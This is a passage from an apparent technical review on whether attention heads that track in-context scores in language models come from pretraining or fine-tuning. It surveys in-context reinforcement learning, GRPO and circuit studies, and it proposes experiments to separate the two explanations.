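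The transformer can then improve at a new task with its weights fixed. According to Song and colleagues, this worked even on bandit problems (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) where the best options were the opposite of those in training. A memorised preference would have led the model to the wrong options, so it must have used the rewards in its context. The histories include a learner's failures as well as its successes, which makes them far better training data than a tuning log that omits the failures.

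A related method, the decision-pretrained transformer, learns from the right answers instead. The model is trained to predict the best action, which the researchers already know, from a record of actions and rewards in a task. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer this way on simulated mazes. In a new five-by-five grid, it came close to the maximum return after seeing the reward once. It also found shortcuts in more than 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for random moves.

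The model stored intermediate results at the tokens for earlier experiences and retrieved them when it had to choose a move. Fang and Rajan concluded that this was not a standard reinforcement-learning method. It resembles the gathering circuit described earlier, where a score token collects a summary of its attempt, more than an average weighted by reward. In Xie and colleagues' construction, each layer performs one update of temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate of future reward using the reward just received and the estimate for the next state. Training on rewards can therefore lead to several mechanisms, not necessarily to heads whose attention rises with the score.

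Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested how closely decision-pretrained transformers match ideal statistical reasoning on bandit problems. In these problems, the order of past choices and payoffs carries no information about which option is best, so an ideal reasoner would choose the same way if that history were reshuffled. The trained models failed this test and others like it, even when they performed almost as well as Thompson sampling, a strong standard method. A model can evidently use rewards well and still be sensitive to their order, so a position effect in a language model doesn't prove that the model doesn't use scores.

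These experiments show what a transformer can learn, but their training data differ from web text in ways that make learning much easier. Every sequence contains rewards, and without them the model often cannot tell which action is right. Web text usually offers other clues, such as the topic, the wording and the writer's habits, so a model can predict most of it well while ignoring scores. The bandit models also receive each action and its reward in a single token, so they don't have to work out which passage a score refers to. Finally, researchers chose the targets so that the right prediction is the best action or the next step of an algorithm that is improving, whereas the next sentence in ordinary writing is often no better than the last.

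### Finding the documents that use the heads

The two hypotheses predict that reward-tracking heads will be useful on different documents, and a method for selecting training data could help find those documents. *AttentionInfluence* (Hua, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked documents by how much a model's predictions worsen when its retrieval heads are disabled. These heads find and copy information from earlier in the text.

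They first gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model 800 artificial lookup problems. Each contained a list of random 32-character keys paired with sentences, and the model had to reproduce the sentence for a given key. They scored each head by how often it attended most strongly to the token the model was copying, and selected the top 5%. They then ran the model over each document in a corpus twice, once normally and once with those heads masked, and calculated

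$$\text{influence} = \frac{L_{\text{masked}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. If masking raises the loss on one document from 2.0 to 2.1, its influence is 0.05. A rise from 1.0 to 1.08 gives 0.08, so the second document ranks higher even though its loss rose by less. Hua and colleagues compared documents only within a domain, such as mathematics or code, because typical losses differ so much between domains.

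The top-ranked text was useful for training. Hua and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a 241-billion-token corpus, giving extra weight to the top-ranked 20%. The model's average benchmark score was 45.3, compared with 44.5 for a model trained on the original corpus, with larger gains on some reasoning and knowledge tests.

To adapt the method, researchers would mask reward-tracking heads instead. They would need a base model whose training data are public, and they should use randomly ordered scores to choose the heads so that they don't pick ones that merely favour recent text. Masking an equal number of other heads from the same layers would show how much of the damage is specific to the reward-tracking ones. If the most influential documents are attempt logs and rated reviews, that would point to direct training, while election results and tables of company accounts would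 make reuse look more likely.

The document average would need to be replaced, though, because it can hide an increase in loss on a few tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token log has an average loss of 2.0, and masking raises the loss by 0.5 on the 20 tokens where the next attempt differs from the last. The average rises by only 0.01, for an influence of 0.005, which could easily go unnoticed among documents whose loss rises slightly throughout. Ranking short passages by their increase in loss would reveal such cases. It would also show whether the heads help predict the next attempt or only the next score.

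Even a clear result would only identify the documents on which the heads are useful now, and the heads may have formed on different ones. For example, a head that formed on election results could later become useful on tuning logs, which would then rank highly. Determining which documents produced the heads would require retraining without the suspected ones, which is one of the tests in a later section.

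## What fine-tuning could add or change

Fine-tuning could create reward-tracking heads, strengthen heads that formed in pretraining, or change when the model uses them. Studies of other kinds of attention head offer some evidence for all three, but in the clearest comparisons, fine-tuning mostly built on heads that already existed. The usual form of reinforcement learning uses scores to update the model but never includes them in the model's input.

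### Rewards that stay outside the prompt

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for training models to reason. The model writes several responses to one problem, and a program gives each a training reward $R_i$. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how each response did relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

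Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the advantages for groups of five responses, with rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If one answer is right, it gets an advantage of +1.79 and the four wrong ones get −0.45 each. If four are right, they get +0.45 each and the wrong one gets −1.79.

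GRPO weights outputs by their centred scores, much as the attention head in Kaneko and Baldwin's proof does, but the training program does the weighting. The scores don't enter the prompt, so a reward-tracking head would have none to attend to. Preference training doesn't directly teach the model to read scores either, because the label marking the better response also stays outside the model's input.

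Fine-tuning might indirectly train heads that find good earlier attempts. A long reasoning response can contain several attempts at the same problem, and rewarding the right final answer favours responses that return to the most promising one. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the number of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per response. However, the model would usually have to recognise good attempts from their content, since they have no numerical scores attached.

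### Fine-tuning data that show scores

Some fine-tuning data do put scores in the text. How much they teach depends on whether the model has to compare several scored attempts.

In judging tasks, the model reads a response and writes a grade. Kaneko and Baldwin cite a 2024 self-rewarding method by Yuan and colleagues, in which a model scores its own responses. Such tasks, like predicting the star rating at the end of a review, teach a model to produce scores but not to use them.

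In revision tasks, the model sees feedback on an attempt and is asked for another. *MAGE* (2026), a training method for language agents (models that act in an environment over many steps), has the model write a reflection after each episode and keeps the reflections in a memory for later episodes. The model has to rank attempts only when the context holds several, since with one attempt and one comment it just needs to read the comment.

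Coding agents come closer to a context that contains both attempts and their scores. An agent edits a program, runs the tests, and sees the results in its context before editing again. Unlike many published tuning logs, the agent's transcript keeps the failed attempts, which make the scores informative.

Researchers could count the examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data that list several scored attempts at one task. Without such a count, it is hard to say whether the two Olmo models in Kaneko and Baldwin's study were trained on thousands of these examples or almost none.

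### Training models to learn within the context

A few recent projects use meta-reinforcement learning to train language models to improve over repeated attempts. This method rewards a model for how well it learns a new task rather than how well it does on a single try.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gives an agent several episodes in the same environment. The environment resets between episodes, but its rules and rewards stay the same, and the full transcript of earlier episodes remains in the agent's context. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) explains that this can change what a model learns because training on separate episodes does not reward an agent for gathering information that helps only in a later episode. In a partly visible maze, for example, the best plan is to explore and find the target in the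 first episode, then go straight to it in the second.

*MAGE* applies the idea to games against a pool of opponents and trains on the reward from the final episode. Earlier episodes can therefore raise the reward only through what the model learns from them. This directly trains the model to use past experience in the context, which ordinary GRPO does not do.

Even so, such training need not produce reward-tracking heads. In the maze, the agent can remember where the target was without comparing any rewards. In *MAGE*, the reflections might already include which strategy worked, so the model could rely on them and ignore the scores. Better performance after this training would show that the model uses its earlier episodes, but showing that it uses their scores would require separate tests.

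The case for these methods rests partly on the weaknesses of ordinary training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* argues that agents trained with standard reinforcement learning often settle on a fixed way of acting and struggle to adapt to new tasks. Song and colleagues are more optimistic about what models can already do, but they write that language models in bandit tasks often need outside help and still can't compete with standard algorithms.

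The skill may also be hard to train. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training agents to keep learning over a long series of tasks, reports that one approach failed in early experiments on a game called FrozenLake-Obscure. Finer-grained credit assignment, which divides the reward more precisely among the steps that led to it, made the training work.

These projects came too late to explain the heads in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, and probably those in Olmo 3. If fine-tuning produced those heads, it must have done so with more ordinary data.

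### Creating, strengthening and gating

The three possible effects of fine-tuning make different predictions about the base model.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Heads in the base model | Influence of scores on the base model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Creates heads | The heads that matter later do not yet track scores | Little or none, whatever the prompt |
| Strengthens heads | The same heads track scores, but contribute less | Same direction, but smaller |
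| Gates heads (changes when they are active) | The same heads track scores once a prompt activates them | Small with some prompts, full-sized with others |

Fine-tuning can strengthen a head without changing its Score Extraction Index. Suppose a head's scaled products for the slogan scores 41, 58 and 73 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the base model and 1, 2 and 3 after fine-tuning. The index is a perfect 1 both times. But if we ignore the rest of the prompt, the attention weights change from 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37 to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the head attends only slightly more to the best slogan's score than to the worst's in the base model, and much more after fine-tuning.

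Researchers can easily mistake gating for creation. If a head responds to scores only when the prompt looks like a user request, a researcher who tests the base model with a differently worded prompt may miss the head and wrongly conclude that fine-tuning created it. Fine-tuning could also combine these changes, for example by strengthening one head and creating several others that work with it.

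### An entity-tracking circuit that grew

The most detailed comparison of base and fine-tuned models uses a task with no scores. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both trained on arithmetic. They gave the models descriptions of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked them to complete "Box F contains the".

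To find the heads responsible, they replaced the signals passing between heads with signals from a different prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. This gave a circuit of 72 heads in the base model. They then tested the same 72 heads in all four models, with every other head's output held at its average.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
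|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero, so the base model's circuit clearly survived fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that it recovers at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy. That figure makes the circuit look a little better than it should, because its accuracy in the base model, 0.66, is already 80% of Goat-7B's 0.82. Goat-7B keeps only 7 of the 16 percentage points it gained when the original heads are used alone.

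Much of the gain therefore depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues repeated their search in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so fine-tuning strengthened and enlarged the circuit without changing how it worked.

They also copied head outputs from the tuned models into the base model while both read the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the answer was enough to raise the base model to the tuned models' accuracy. But they chose these heads from the larger circuits, so the result doesn't show that the original heads would have been enough.

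This circuit resembles the lookup circuit for scored contexts described earlier. Some heads find the position of the right object, others pass that position on, and the last group uses it to fetch the object. So a base model can look up an item by its position. Here it only has to match a box label to find that position, but with scores it would have to compare numbers, and the experiment gives no evidence that it can do both.

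Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved the tracking of what boxes contain far more than fine-tuning on conversations did, even though the arithmetic data contained no boxes. Fine-tuning could similarly strengthen heads that respond to scores even if the data contain no scored contexts, so searching the data for such contexts could miss the relevant examples.

### Retrieval heads that stayed in place

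In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues compared more models but looked less closely at each. They hid an unrelated sentence in a long text and asked each model to repeat it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that get the head's strongest attention as the model copies them.

Each model went through about 600 of these tests. Only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. The correlation across heads was above 0.8 between base models and their variants, including chat versions of Mistral and Qwen models, but below 0.1 between different model families.

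The low correlation between families is less informative than it looks, because head numbers are arbitrary and there is no reason to expect head 5 of layer 20 to do the same job in two separately trained models. The high correlation within families is good evidence that fine-tuning left most retrieval heads where they were, since a match that close would be very unlikely by chance.

The correlation between base and tuned models' retrieval scores can't rule out a few new heads. Roughly half to three-quarters of heads scored exactly zero, and a small number of strong heads largely determines the correlation, so fine-tuning could add a few weak retrieval heads and hardly change it. A model may have only a few reward-tracking heads in total, since Kaneko and Baldwin found only 7 to 31 high-index heads per model. A comparison of base and tuned models would therefore have to follow individual heads.

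Pretraining can also readily explain retrieval heads, as it can induction heads, because almost any document gives a model practice in copying. If a model uses retrieval heads to copy the words of its best attempt, it probably learned that last step in pretraining, but this is little evidence of where it learned to identify the best attempt.

### Heads that seem to emerge in post-training

Park and colleagues make the best case that fine-tuning creates new heads. Their small Qwen mathematics model started with a circuit of 56 heads. Supervised tuning on worked solutions added 34, while GRPO on the same dataset added 19. Most of the heads added by supervised tuning stayed active. Under GRPO, the set of new heads kept changing, and its size rose and fell with the training reward.

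The supervised run may have added more heads than the main GRPO run simply because it changed the weights more. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 40 times that of the GRPO run. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that supervised examples create heads while reinforcement learning mostly rearranges them.

The heads also may not be new. Park and colleagues built the circuits for the original and tuned models from different text. The prompts for the original model included openings such as "To determine", while those for the tuned models had openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that the original model would have used on the second kind of text could look like a product of fine-tuning. They also discarded connections below a strength threshold, so a head whose connections grew only slightly stronger could count as new.

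One ablation suggests that some of the attention heads attributed to supervised tuning were already important before it. Switching off about ten of these heads reduced accuracy on AMC, a mathematics contest, from 38.5% to nearly zero. The model scored 38.5% before tuning, so the ablation seems to have been done on the original model. If so, fine-tuning can't have created these heads, though it may have changed what they do.

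Removing a head's output completely is also an imprecise test, because it can disrupt layers that rely on the head's usual output. Park and colleagues instead replaced the outputs of five heads in a distilled model with their averages. Accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50%, whether the five were "reasoning" heads or heads from the original circuit.

Finally, the study's original model was an Instruct release, so even a perfect comparison would show only what the later training added. It could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of the earlier instruction tuning. For scores, the study is mainly a warning about method. To show that fine-tuning created a reward-tracking head, a study needs to start from a base model, use the same prompt in both models, and measure the head's strength without relying on a cut-off.

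### Heads that switch a mode on and off

Zhu and colleagues found strong evidence of gating in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without long reasoning. To turn reasoning off, the chat template inserts an empty four-token reasoning block before the answer. When they applied GRPO with reasoning turned off, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, still well below the original model's 0.74 with reasoning on.

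The researchers suspected that GRPO training had mainly made the model slip back into its reasoning mode. When they scaled up the resulting weight changes, accuracy rose to 0.72 at most. With the changes tripled, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the model had never opened one. The original model produced no such marker in 1,260 responses with reasoning off.

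A small set of heads controlled the mode. In the original 8B model, Zhu and colleagues took the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block and stopped them from attending to it. This moved the model's average activations 78% of the way to reasoning mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to randomly chosen heads.

They then tested whether GRPO had acted through these heads by running the original model on fixed text and replacing one head's output at a time with that head's output after training. Replacing head 19 of layer 18 reproduced 44% of the shift in activations that GRPO had caused. In the original model, that head gave a quarter of its attention to the four tokens of the empty block, which put it in the top 0.2% of heads. In all three model sizes they tested, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the block.

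The head experiments measured only activations. To test accuracy, Zhu and colleagues used eight directions in each layer's activations that separate the two modes. Restoring the original values along those directions removed 75% of the gain from GRPO, compared with 22% for eight control directions. The sample was small: in 180 attempts, the tuned model lost 30 of the 40 additional correct answers it had given.

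The training reward depended only on the final answer, but correct responses tended to look slightly more like the model's reasoning mode than incorrect responses to the same question. GRPO favoured the correct responses, so training also changed the mode. A single update computed from these rewards moved the model slightly towards the reasoning mode, and shuffling the advantages within each group removed the effect.

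Reinforcement learning could gate reward-tracking heads by the same process. If prompts contain scored attempts and responses that use the scores tend to be better, GRPO will favour those responses, and the model may come to use existing heads more often. But ordinary training prompts contain no scored attempts, so this pressure would have to come from agent tasks or something similar.

The parallel with pretraining is weaker because Zhu and colleagues started from released Qwen3 models. Earlier fine-tuning had already trained those models in both modes, and may have produced the heads that switch between them. The switch is also unusually simple, since the same four tokens appear every time. In a scored context, the corresponding trigger might be the closing request for a higher score, or the chat format itself. A base model has seen fewer such requests in training, so it might use the scores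 in a plain log of attempts but not in a chat-style prompt.

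## Tests that would tell pretraining from fine-tuning

Measuring the same heads in a base model and in every later version of it is the most direct way to find out where reward-tracking heads come from. Public checkpoints make this possible for the two Olmo 3 models in which Kaneko and Baldwin reported such heads. The measurements would show when the heads form, but researchers would have to retrain a model on altered data to find out which text produces them. Neither Kaneko and Baldwin nor Song and colleagues ran either kind of test.

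### Learning from rewards in Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence from a different internal signal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, they examined how Llama 3 70B learns from rewards in its prompt. In their Two-Step Task, the model picks left or right, which takes it to one of two states, and then picks left or right again to earn points. The first choice earns no points itself, so the model has to learn where it leads. Choices were random in the first seven of each run's 30 episodes, and the model often found the best route.

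Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, predicted the model's choices better than a version that considers only immediate rewards. It keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it using the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount, 0.99 in this study. Suppose the current estimate for going left is 4, and going left gives no reward but leads to a state where the best action is worth 7. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 7 − 4 = 2.93, so the estimate should rise.

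Demircan and colleagues searched for this error with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in block 34 of 80 correlated with the error at 0.58. Switching it off reduced the model's reward and made its choices less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make the choices less like Q-learning, but this comparison is weak because such a feature may hardly be active in the task.

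Demircan and colleagues conclude that in-context reinforcement learning can emerge from language pretraining alone. Their results would be strong evidence for this if they used a base model. However, the name "Llama 3 70B" could refer to either the base model or the Instruct release, and Kaneko and Baldwin use nearly the same name for the Instruct version. Demircan and colleagues describe their model as trained only to predict the next token, which is true of the base model but not of the Instruct release. Most of their results also held in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, whose names are also ambiguous.

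Even if all three were base models, the study found features, not attention heads. One of its comparisons also suggests that Llama does something more complicated than copying the best attempt. The comparison used a "look-up" rule, which repeats the action the highest-scoring episode took in the current state. In a seven-by-seven grid with random starting points, this rule predicted a Q-learning agent's moves at about chance level, while Llama learned to predict them. A base model could therefore use rewards well without any reward-tracking heads.

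Another of their tasks had no rewards. The model read a sequence of words generated by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes, and had to predict the next word. Its features correlated much more with a temporal-difference error about future words (up to 0.60) than with surprise at the next word (0.18). Switching off one such feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3%, near the maximum possible 25%, to 18.9%. This fits the reuse hypothesis, since a feature that helps predict ordinary sequences could also help a model learn from rewards.

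Earlier work on language models as reinforcement learners has a similar problem. Kaneko and Baldwin credit a 2023 paper by Brooks and colleagues with showing that such models can carry out policy iteration in the prompt, repeatedly estimating how good actions are and choosing better ones. Song and colleagues list work by Brooks and by Mirchandani and colleagues among studies that use "pretrained LLMs". But they also call their own fine-tuned models "pretrained", so the word doesn't rule out instruction tuning. These studies also look at the models' behavior, which leaves open whether reward-tracking heads are responsible for it.

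### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

The simplest test is to give a base model and its tuned version the same scored contexts, with the scores in random order, and compare their attention heads. If pretraining produced the reward-tracking heads, some of the base model's heads should already follow the scores. If fine-tuning produced them, the base model's Score Extraction Indices (SEIs) should scatter around zero.

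The choice of prompt could easily spoil the comparison. Kaneko and Baldwin's prompts end by asking for a higher-scoring output. A base model might continue such a prompt with another request, or with a comment from an imaginary reader, instead of a better slogan. A log that stops partway through is safer, because writing the next entry is ordinary next-token prediction:

```
Notes on a slogan for a bicycle repair shop.
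Each new version builds on the best one so far.

text: Your bike, back on the road by Friday.
score: 58

text: Flat today, rolling tomorrow.
score: 73

text: We fix bikes.
score: 41

text:
```

The best slogan is in the middle of the log, so a head that favours the first or last entry would miss it. Researchers should give both models this log and a chat-style request, so that they don't conclude fine-tuning created a head when it only changed when the head is active.

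Comparing the quality of new slogans is also unfair to the base model, which may write worse slogans for reasons that have nothing to do with scores. It would be better to take a fixed continuation $y^*$ and measure how much the true scores raise its probability:

$$\Delta = \log p(y^* \mid \text{true scores}) - \log p(y^* \mid \text{shuffled scores})$$

For the log above, $y^*$ could be "Flat this morning, rolling by noon.", which builds on the slogan that scored 73. If its log-probability is −18.0 with the true scores and −18.4 when the 73 is attached to another slogan, $\Delta$ is 0.4, and the true scores make the continuation about 1.5 times as likely. Both models read the same words, and neither has to follow an instruction.

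Demircan and colleagues used a similar method in a five-by-five grid. The prompt contained the moves and rewards of a Q-learning agent, and Llama only had to predict the next move. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones. Swapping the plus and minus signs hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards, perhaps because the swapped rewards still marked the goal as the one square with a different number. A model could use scores this way without preferring high ones, so the slogan test should also include inverted scores.

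The way researchers select heads can create a false difference between the models. Suppose they pick the 12 heads with the highest SEI in the tuned model and then measure the same heads in the base model. Some of the 12 will have scored high partly by chance, so their scores would tend to fall in any second measurement, even in the tuned model. The fall would look like evidence that fine-tuning had strengthened them. Researchers can avoid this by selecting the heads on half of the prompts and comparing the two models on the other half.

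A strict cut-off causes a similar problem. With a threshold of 0.6, a head whose SEI is 0.58 in the base model and 0.62 in the tuned model would look new. Plotting each head's SEI in the base model against its SEI in the tuned model would avoid this.

Even if researchers find the heads in the base model, those heads might not affect its output. To check, researchers could replace each head's output with its average and see whether $\Delta$ falls. If it falls in the tuned model but not in the base model, the heads existed before fine-tuning but did not yet affect which slogans the base model favoured. If $\Delta$ is already near zero in the base model, researchers can't learn much from the test and would first have to find a task on which the base model uses scores.

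### Matching individual heads

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each head in the tuned model has an exact counterpart in the base model, and researchers can check whether the same heads qualify as reward-tracking in both. If pretraining produced these heads and fine-tuning left them in place, the two models' sets of reward-tracking heads should be nearly the same. If fine-tuning created its own set, the two sets should overlap no more than expected by chance.

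Suppose 12 of 256 heads qualify in each model, the number that Kaneko and Baldwin report for Llama3-8B. If the two lists were unrelated, the average overlap would be 12 × 12 / 256, or 0.56 heads. The probability of exactly $k$ shared heads is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{12}{k}\binom{244}{12-k}}{\binom{256}{12}}$$

The terms from $k = 4$ upwards sum to about 0.11%, or about 1 in 900, so four shared heads would seem to settle the question.

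But this calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a qualifying head could be anywhere in the model. In Llama3-8B, the heads were most common in layers 24 to 28, and two unrelated lists would overlap more if both came from those five layers. The second is that the model has 256 heads in total, which is doubtful because it has 1,024 query heads.

| Where the 12 heads in each list could be | Number of heads | Average overlap by chance | Chance of four or more |
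|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, using the reported total | 256 | 0.56 | 0.11% |
| Layers 24–28, using the reported total | 40 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Anywhere, counting query heads | 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.0005% |
| Layers 24–28, counting query heads | 160 | 0.9 | 0.7% |

If all the heads came from a pool of 40, chance could easily produce four shared heads, and the lists would have to share eight before the probability of a chance overlap that large fell to about 0.2%. Query heads that share a key-value head also use the same keys, so if one follows the scores, the others are more likely to, and the lists will contain clusters. Researchers could account for both effects by shuffling the qualifying groups of heads within each layer many times and counting how often the shuffled lists overlap as much as the real ones.

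Researchers also need to know the highest overlap they could expect between the base and tuned models' lists of heads, since measurement noise alone would keep the lists from matching perfectly. They can find this by comparing two lists from the same model, each based on half of the prompts. If those lists share only eight of 12 heads, then eight shared heads between the base and tuned models would be as good a match as the method can detect.

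A low overlap could mean either that fine-tuning created reward-tracking heads from nothing or that it strengthened heads that already responded weakly to scores. The heads' SEIs in the base model can help distinguish the two. If the heads that qualify only after fine-tuning had SEIs of 0.3 to 0.5 before it, fine-tuning probably built on an existing tendency. SEIs spread evenly around zero would suggest that fine-tuning created the tendency.

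A high overlap could also be misleading if the prompts list scores in ascending order, because heads that track position would probably survive fine-tuning just as well.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared "value neurons" in two models trained from the same base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in different reinforcement-learning runs. Value neurons are single coordinates of a model's activations that predict whether its own answer will be correct, rather than tracking scores in a prompt. The two models' sets of value neurons overlapped more than randomly chosen sets would.

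The two models were tuned separately from the same base model, so the overlap suggests that the base model at least influenced which neurons ended up with this role. But because the comparison included only the tuned models, it does not show that the neurons already had the role in the base model. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection may partly pick out coordinates with unusually large activations, which could match between the models even if they have nothing to do with reward.

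The same approach could help when a base model is not public. For Qwen3-32B, it would mean comparing two models that developers had tuned separately from the unreleased base. Comparing two further-trained copies of the released model would not show where the heads came from, because both copies would inherit them whether they arose in pretraining or fine-tuning.

### Measuring at every stage

Measuring the reward-tracking heads before and after each training stage would separate the effect of ordinary pretraining text from that of midtraining, which a comparison of base and tuned models cannot do.

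Olmo 3 is the obvious choice for this test because its data and checkpoints are public. For the Think models, researchers could measure the heads at the end of pretraining, midtraining, long-document training, supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. If ordinary text is enough to produce the heads, they should be present by the end of the main pretraining stage. If they first appear in the checkpoint from the end of midtraining, the claim that they exist before fine-tuning would still be correct, but the claim that ordinary text is enough would lose its best support.

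Midtraining has about one fifty-ninth as many tokens as the main stage. If a head's SEI rose by 0.3 in each stage, it would have risen about 59 times as fast per token in midtraining. That would be a good reason to look closely at the midtraining data, but it wouldn't prove that the instructions in the data were responsible. Developers commonly lower the learning rate late in training, which can improve a model at many tasks regardless of the data. A fair control would start from the end of pretraining and train on additional ordinary text, with the same learning-rate schedule as midtraining.

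An early checkpoint might also fail the test because it can't yet compare numbers. The earlier passage about the populations of three towns can test this. If a checkpoint can complete that passage but shows no reward-tracking heads on the slogan log, it can compare numbers but may not yet have learned to do so with scored attempts. If it fails at both, the missing heads may reflect a general difficulty with numbers.

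Another complication is that a Think model usually begins its response to a chat prompt by reasoning instead of writing the requested slogan. Kaneko and Baldwin took the query from the position where the model starts to write, so in the Olmo models it may belong to the first words of the reasoning, whereas a base model would be about to write the slogan. Giving every checkpoint the unfinished log without the chat format would at least put them all at the same point in the same text.

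Results from the long-document stage also need careful interpretation, because this stage can change how heads attend to distant text. If the test prompt is too long for earlier checkpoints to handle well, a head that formed earlier might seem to first appear at this stage. Keeping the logs in the prompt short would avoid this.

Heads that appear during supervised fine-tuning could come from scored attempts in the fine-tuning text, while heads that appear during reinforcement learning would more likely come from an indirect effect.

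### Swapping parts between the models

Measurements at each stage can show that a head changed, but not whether the head itself is different or is simply receiving different input. A head's scaled query-key product depends on both:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the head, but the vectors $x_t$ and $x_j$ come from earlier layers. So fine-tuning may leave those matrices unchanged while making the score easier to read from the vectors.

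Researchers can separate these effects by combining the matrices from one model with the vectors from the other. They can do this with stored activations, without generating any text. Here is an invented example of the SEIs they might find for one head.

| | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices from the base model | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Matrices from the tuned model | 0.15 | 0.65 |

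Nearly all the change comes from the vectors. The base model's head would have followed the scores if earlier layers had supplied them in the right form, so fine-tuning changed those layers more than the head. If the two lower cells were high and the two upper cells low, the change would be in the head. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning changed only a small share of a model's weights, and only slightly. This makes changes in a few heads, or in their inputs, more plausible than changes throughout the whole circuit.

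Researchers can then test whether the change affects the model's output. They can run both models on the same text and replace a head's output in one model with that head's output from the other, as Prakash and colleagues did with the entity-tracking heads. For example, $\Delta$, the effect of true scores on the better continuation, might average 0.05 in the base model and 0.30 in the tuned one.

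Researchers could first put the base model's head outputs into the tuned model. If $\Delta$ stays near 0.30, those outputs were already sufficient, as the continuity reading predicts, and fine-tuning improved something else. If it falls to 0.05, the improvement depends on what fine-tuning changed in those heads or their inputs.

Putting the tuned model's head outputs into the base model tests whether the base model's later layers can already use them. If $\Delta$ rises to 0.25, they can, and the base model lacked only the right signal from the heads. If $\Delta$ doesn't change, fine-tuning probably also had to teach the later layers to use the heads' output.

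Zhu and colleagues also moved activations from their further-trained Qwen3-8B into the original model, always computing them on the same tokens. This transferred a considerable part of the gain in accuracy. The original model had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment shows how to trace the effect of further training, but not what comes from pretraining.

Exchanging outputs cannot isolate a head's own contribution, because its output also reflects every change in earlier layers. Moving the head's weights avoids this problem, but grouped-query attention makes that hard to do for one head. In Llama3-8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so moving one head's key matrix also changes three others. Researchers would have to move the whole group, or move only the query and output matrices, which belong to a single head.

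Either kind of exchange can also do damage through a mismatch between the two models. For example, later layers in the base model have never received vectors from the tuned model, which might itself cause a fall in $\Delta$. Exchanging the same number of other heads from the same layers would show how much harm a mismatch usually does. A lack of effect is ambiguous too, because other heads that follow the scores may compensate for the exchanged one.

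### Retraining with different documents

All the tests so far use existing models, and none can show which documents produced the heads. To find that out, researchers would have to train several small models that differ only in their data.

Researchers would train one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with attempt logs, rated reviews and other scored documents replaced by an equal amount of similar text. If the heads come directly from scored documents, removing those documents should prevent the heads from forming, or at least weaken them. If the reuse hypothesis is right, the heads should form anyway, because the corpus would still contain election results and company accounts.

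A third model would get extra attempt logs, with the attempts in random order and each new attempt based on the best earlier one. A fourth would get the same logs with the scores shuffled. Both models would see the same words, numbers and layout, but only the third could use the scores to predict the next attempt. Heads that appeared only in the third model would have come from the information in the scores, not the format.

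The third model is also a check against a false negative, because a small model might fail to form reward-tracking heads whatever its data contain. In Demircan and colleagues' Two-Step Task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama performed at about chance, and a model that researchers can afford to train repeatedly would be much smaller. If the third model forms no reward-tracking heads even with the extra logs, the absence of these heads in the other models is uninformative.

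The size of the corpus matters for the same reason. If one token in ten thousand belonged to an attempt log, a corpus the size of the one Korbak and colleagues used would contain about 332,000 such tokens, or roughly 1,700 logs of 200 tokens each. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would contain 590 million such tokens. So even if ordinary text produced no heads in the small models, it might still produce them in a large one.

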